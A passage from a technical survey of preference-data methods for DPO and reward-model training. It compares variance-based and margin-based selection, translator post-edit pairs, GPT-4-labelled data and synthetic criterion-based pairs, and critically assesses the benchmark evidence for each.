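This preference variance is 0 if all answers have the same score, and it can't exceed 0.25. It is 0.05 for two answers whose scores differ by 1, and 0.24 if they differ by 5.

The paper supports the measure with a proof that low variance limits the size of a DPO update. Taken literally, the bound would make the first update zero, because the policy and the starting model are identical at that point and every predicted preference is 50%. DPO does learn from its first update, so the case for the measure must rest on the experiments.

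In experiments by Guo and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on the half of the prompts with the highest variance reached a length-corrected win rate of 36.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0 for each of two datasets, compared with 34.9% and 33.6% for random halves. Training on 10% of UltraFeedback's prompts gave 34.3%, higher than the 32.5% from the full dataset. GPT-4 scored the answers in that dataset, as Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) report in *UltraFeedback*, and *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) also classes it as AI feedback, although Guo and colleagues describe the labels as human and present their result as a way to save human annotation. The test therefore shows that a developer can do without most of GPT-4's labels. Human labels are noisier, so developers may need more of them to average out the noise.

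In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model score answers from several models, and found that the prompts with the lowest variance in these scores made the best training data, which seems to contradict the previous result. Training on these prompts gained 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 4.6 on ArenaHard over training on prompts with higher variance. The conflict may arise because the two measures of variance are different. Scores from different models vary most when a weak model fails completely, and a strong policy learns little from such a pair. Answers from a single policy vary when that policy is inconsistent. All the labels in this study also came from models.

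#### Selecting after the labels exist

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, did use human labels. They took the Reddit summary comparisons and Anthropic's dialogues, selected 2,000 pairs from each, and trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO. Their method gives each pair two margins, one from an existing reward model and one from the implicit reward of a small policy trained on 2,000 random pairs. It converts each margin into a probability that the label is right and combines them:

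$$P = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)}$$

Two probabilities of 0.9 give 0.99, but 0.9 and 0.2 give only 0.69, so a pair needs support from both sources to rank near the top. GPT-4 judged the resulting policies:

| Training pairs | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 at random | 46.5% | 84.3% |
| 2,000 with the largest reward model margin | 66.3% | 82.3% |
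| 2,000 with the largest implicit reward margin | 30.8% | 92.3% |
| 2,000 by both | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| All pairs | 36.8% | 92.0% |

Each source alone failed on one of the tasks. The existing reward model did no better than random selection on the dialogues, although it was among the best of its size on RewardBench. Combining the two sources was much safer, and for summaries it beat training on all pairs by a wide margin.

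Selecting data this way saves computing time, but it doesn't reduce annotation, because the method needs to know which output people preferred to calculate a margin. It also changes what the policy learns, because the human judgements it keeps are mainly those that already match two models' preferences. This removes annotators' careless mistakes, but also any human preferences that the models lack. Evaluation with GPT-4 as the judge is unlikely to reveal the loss of those preferences.

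Preference pairs may still be useful when the two answers have similar scores. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained separate policies on 5,000 easy, medium and hard pairs from UltraFeedback, and DPO did worse as the pairs became harder. They suggest running DPO on the easy pairs, then fine-tuning on only the preferred answers from the hard ones, here 7,387 pairs with score differences below 0.5. This did better than plain DPO on three benchmarks judged by language models. Unlike DPO, fine-tuning on the preferred answer doesn't train the model against a rejected answer that is almost as good. Someone with a small dataset can use this approach to avoid discarding pairs.

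The value of a selected dataset also depends on the training method. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) chooses answer pairs by active learning, which selects the next items to label based on what the model is still unsure about. For comparison, it also reports results for UltraFeedback's original pairs, which raised the average score on four benchmarks by 0.036 with one preference training method and by 0.181 with another, from a starting score of 0.506. Differences between selection methods are often much smaller than this gap between training methods.

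### Corrections as preferences

Companies that employ translators to correct machine output already have a large collection of comparisons, with the translator's version as the preferred output and the machine's as the rejected one. These pairs suit DPO well because the translator's version may be better than anything the system would have written. Pan and colleagues found that improving the preferred outputs made DPO policies consistently better, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference.

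*Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits* (Berger, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues, 2025) applies preference optimization to translators' corrections at the software company SAP. SAP's dictionary lists 27 German translations of "transfer", and the right one depends on whether the text is about goods, data or a phone call. From years of corrections, the researchers collected 123,518 cases in which the machine had used one valid term and a translator had replaced it with another.

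They first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the corrected texts, then trained it on the pairs. Their loss resembles IPO in setting a fixed target for the gap between the two versions, but it leaves out the starting model because they wanted to change that model's habits. One part of the loss covers only the tokens of the term in question.

| Model | Correct terms |
|---|---|
| Random choice from the dictionary | 24.9% |
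| Before training | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1, with the dictionary entries in the prompt | 37.1% |
| GPT-4.1, without them | 43.5% |
| Fine-tuned on corrected texts | 53.7% |
| Fine-tuned again, with extra weight on terms | 55.8% |
| The same, plus preference training | 56.3% |

The final model was significantly better than the first fine-tuned one, with no significant loss on COMET. But most of the improvement came from imitating the translators. Using the rejected versions added only about half a point beyond the gain from giving the terms extra weight. The highest achievable score is also below 100%, because translators differ in which term they choose and the test accepts only one.

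Corrections help with several shortages at once because they come from real inputs, add a better output, and concern a recent system. The dataset here was not small, but it was a by-product of work the company had already paid for. A bigger limitation is that corrections record only what a translator had time to fix, so a sentence left unchanged might be good or just acceptable.

### Labels from models, and models that already have preferences

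A developer with few human labels can add labels from a language model. The best-known source of such labels is Cui and colleagues' UltraFeedback. They collected 63,967 prompts, had four models from a pool of 17 answer each prompt, and asked GPT-4 to score the answers from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They then trained one reward model on these scores alone and another on the scores combined with three human datasets. The table shows how often each model agreed with people on held-out comparisons.

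| Test data | GPT-4 labels only | GPT-4 and human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogues | 66.7% | 71.0% |
| Reddit summaries | 66.8% | 74.0% |
| Stanford SHP | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| WebGPT answers | 65.1% | 65.2% |

The mixture included human labels for the first three kinds of text but not for the WebGPT answers, where accuracy didn't change. So the model seems to have learned from the human labels what people want in those settings, but little about human preference in general. When the budget is small, this is a reason to collect human labels on the exact task and rely on a model for general preferences. The experiment has no reward model trained on the human data alone, so it doesn't show what GPT-4's labels contributed to the mixture.

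Researchers also usually turn to model labels when judgements have become outdated. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) uses a small scoring model, PairRM, to pick the better of two new answers from the current policy. Deng and colleagues ran three rounds of iterative DPO with a different scorer, using up-to-date outputs that no person had seen. Keeping only the best 5,000 of 20,000 new pairs per round raised the final length-corrected win rate from 44.5% to 48.5%.

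Starting from a pretrained reward model should similarly reduce the number of labels needed, because the model has already learned to score answers for general quality. The evidence is mostly indirect. Böhm and colleagues' scorer needed only 2,500 ratings on top of a pretrained language model, and in the HelpSteer2-Preference experiments, a reward model trained on comparisons scored one point higher if it had first been trained on ratings. However, Deng and colleagues' results on the dialogues show that a strong reward model can be useless for a task with different standards, and RewardBench 2 found that using a reward model built on a different language model from the one being trained can harm PPO training. It is therefore sensible to test a pretrained reward model on a few hundred of one's own judgements before training anything with it.

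### Synthetic pairs against human pairs

In *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) at Tencent report that synthetic preference pairs can outperform human ones. A preference label doesn't include the reason for the preference. If the preferred answer cites its sources and is also clearer and longer, the label doesn't show which of these DPO should reinforce. The researchers therefore build each pair around one explicit criterion.

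A language model writes prompts for which the criterion should matter, and several models answer each prompt 20 times in total. A judge then scores every answer from 1 to 10 twice, once for the criterion and once for overall quality without seeing the criterion. The method keeps a prompt only if answers that meet the criterion also have moderately higher overall quality. For each pair of answers, it computes

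$$\text{AR} = \frac{\Delta_A}{\max(\Delta_A, \Delta_B)}$$

where $\Delta_A$ is the gap in the criterion score and $\Delta_B$ the gap in overall quality. One prompt asks for different ways to say "thank you for your help". A varied list scored 9 on the criterion and 10 overall, while a list of near-duplicates scored 5 and 9. The gaps are 4 and 1, so the ratio is 1 and the pair is acceptable. With gaps of 2 and 5, the ratio would be 0.4, below the cut-off of 0.6, because something other than the criterion probably explains most of the difference.

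The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with DPO on 20,000 such pairs, and separately on 35,000 human-annotated pairs from HelpSteer3:

| Benchmark | Before | Human pairs | Synthetic pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strict | 82.3 | 84.5 | 86.3 |
| IFBench, strict | 25.7 | 32.3 | 35.0 |
| AlpacaEval | 57.0 | 66.5 | 68.6 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 59.0 | 59.0 | 74.5 |

The synthetic pairs also gave better results on all four benchmarks with a 14-billion-parameter model. This consistency matters because the researchers trained each model only once, and only the gap in creative writing is large. IFBench scores move in steps of a third of a point, which suggests that the test has 300 prompts and that the gap there is eight prompts.

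Human judgements still determined what the synthetic pairs taught, because a program had extracted the 35,000 criteria from HelpSteer3's human comparisons. In a more controlled test with criteria from 5,000 human pairs, training on 3,000 synthetic pairs gave a score of 30.3 on IFBench, the same as training on 5,000 human pairs. Using 6,500 synthetic pairs raised the score to 32.3, and doubling the number of pairs again added nothing. This suggests that the method gets somewhat more out of each human comparison. For medical questions, the researchers estimate that producing about 2,000 usable pairs costs $1,600 to $1,900, or close to a dollar each.

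The benchmarks provide limited evidence about human preference. IFEval and IFBench use programs to check whether an answer obeys explicit instructions, such as a required format. Users care about this, but training on pairs built from explicit criteria is nearly practice for such a test, while human verdicts also cover tone, judgement and usefulness, which the benchmarks don't measure. The results also call for caution because in Wang and colleagues' control experiment, which paired answers at random without any judge, the IFBench score still rose from 25.7 to 29.7. Either training on meaningless labels improves scores on this benchmark, or a difference of four points can arise by chance. The synthetic pairs' lead over the human ones was smaller than that, at 2.7 points.

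Language models judge the other two benchmarks, and a language model also chose the synthetic pairs. Different models' judgements often agree, so this resembles testing a translation system with a metric related to the one that selected its outputs. Such a judge puts the human pairs at a disadvantage wherever people and models disagree, even though human judgements can add the most in those cases. A blind comparison of the two trained models by people would be a better test, and about 780 votes would probably be enough to detect a 55% preference for one of them.
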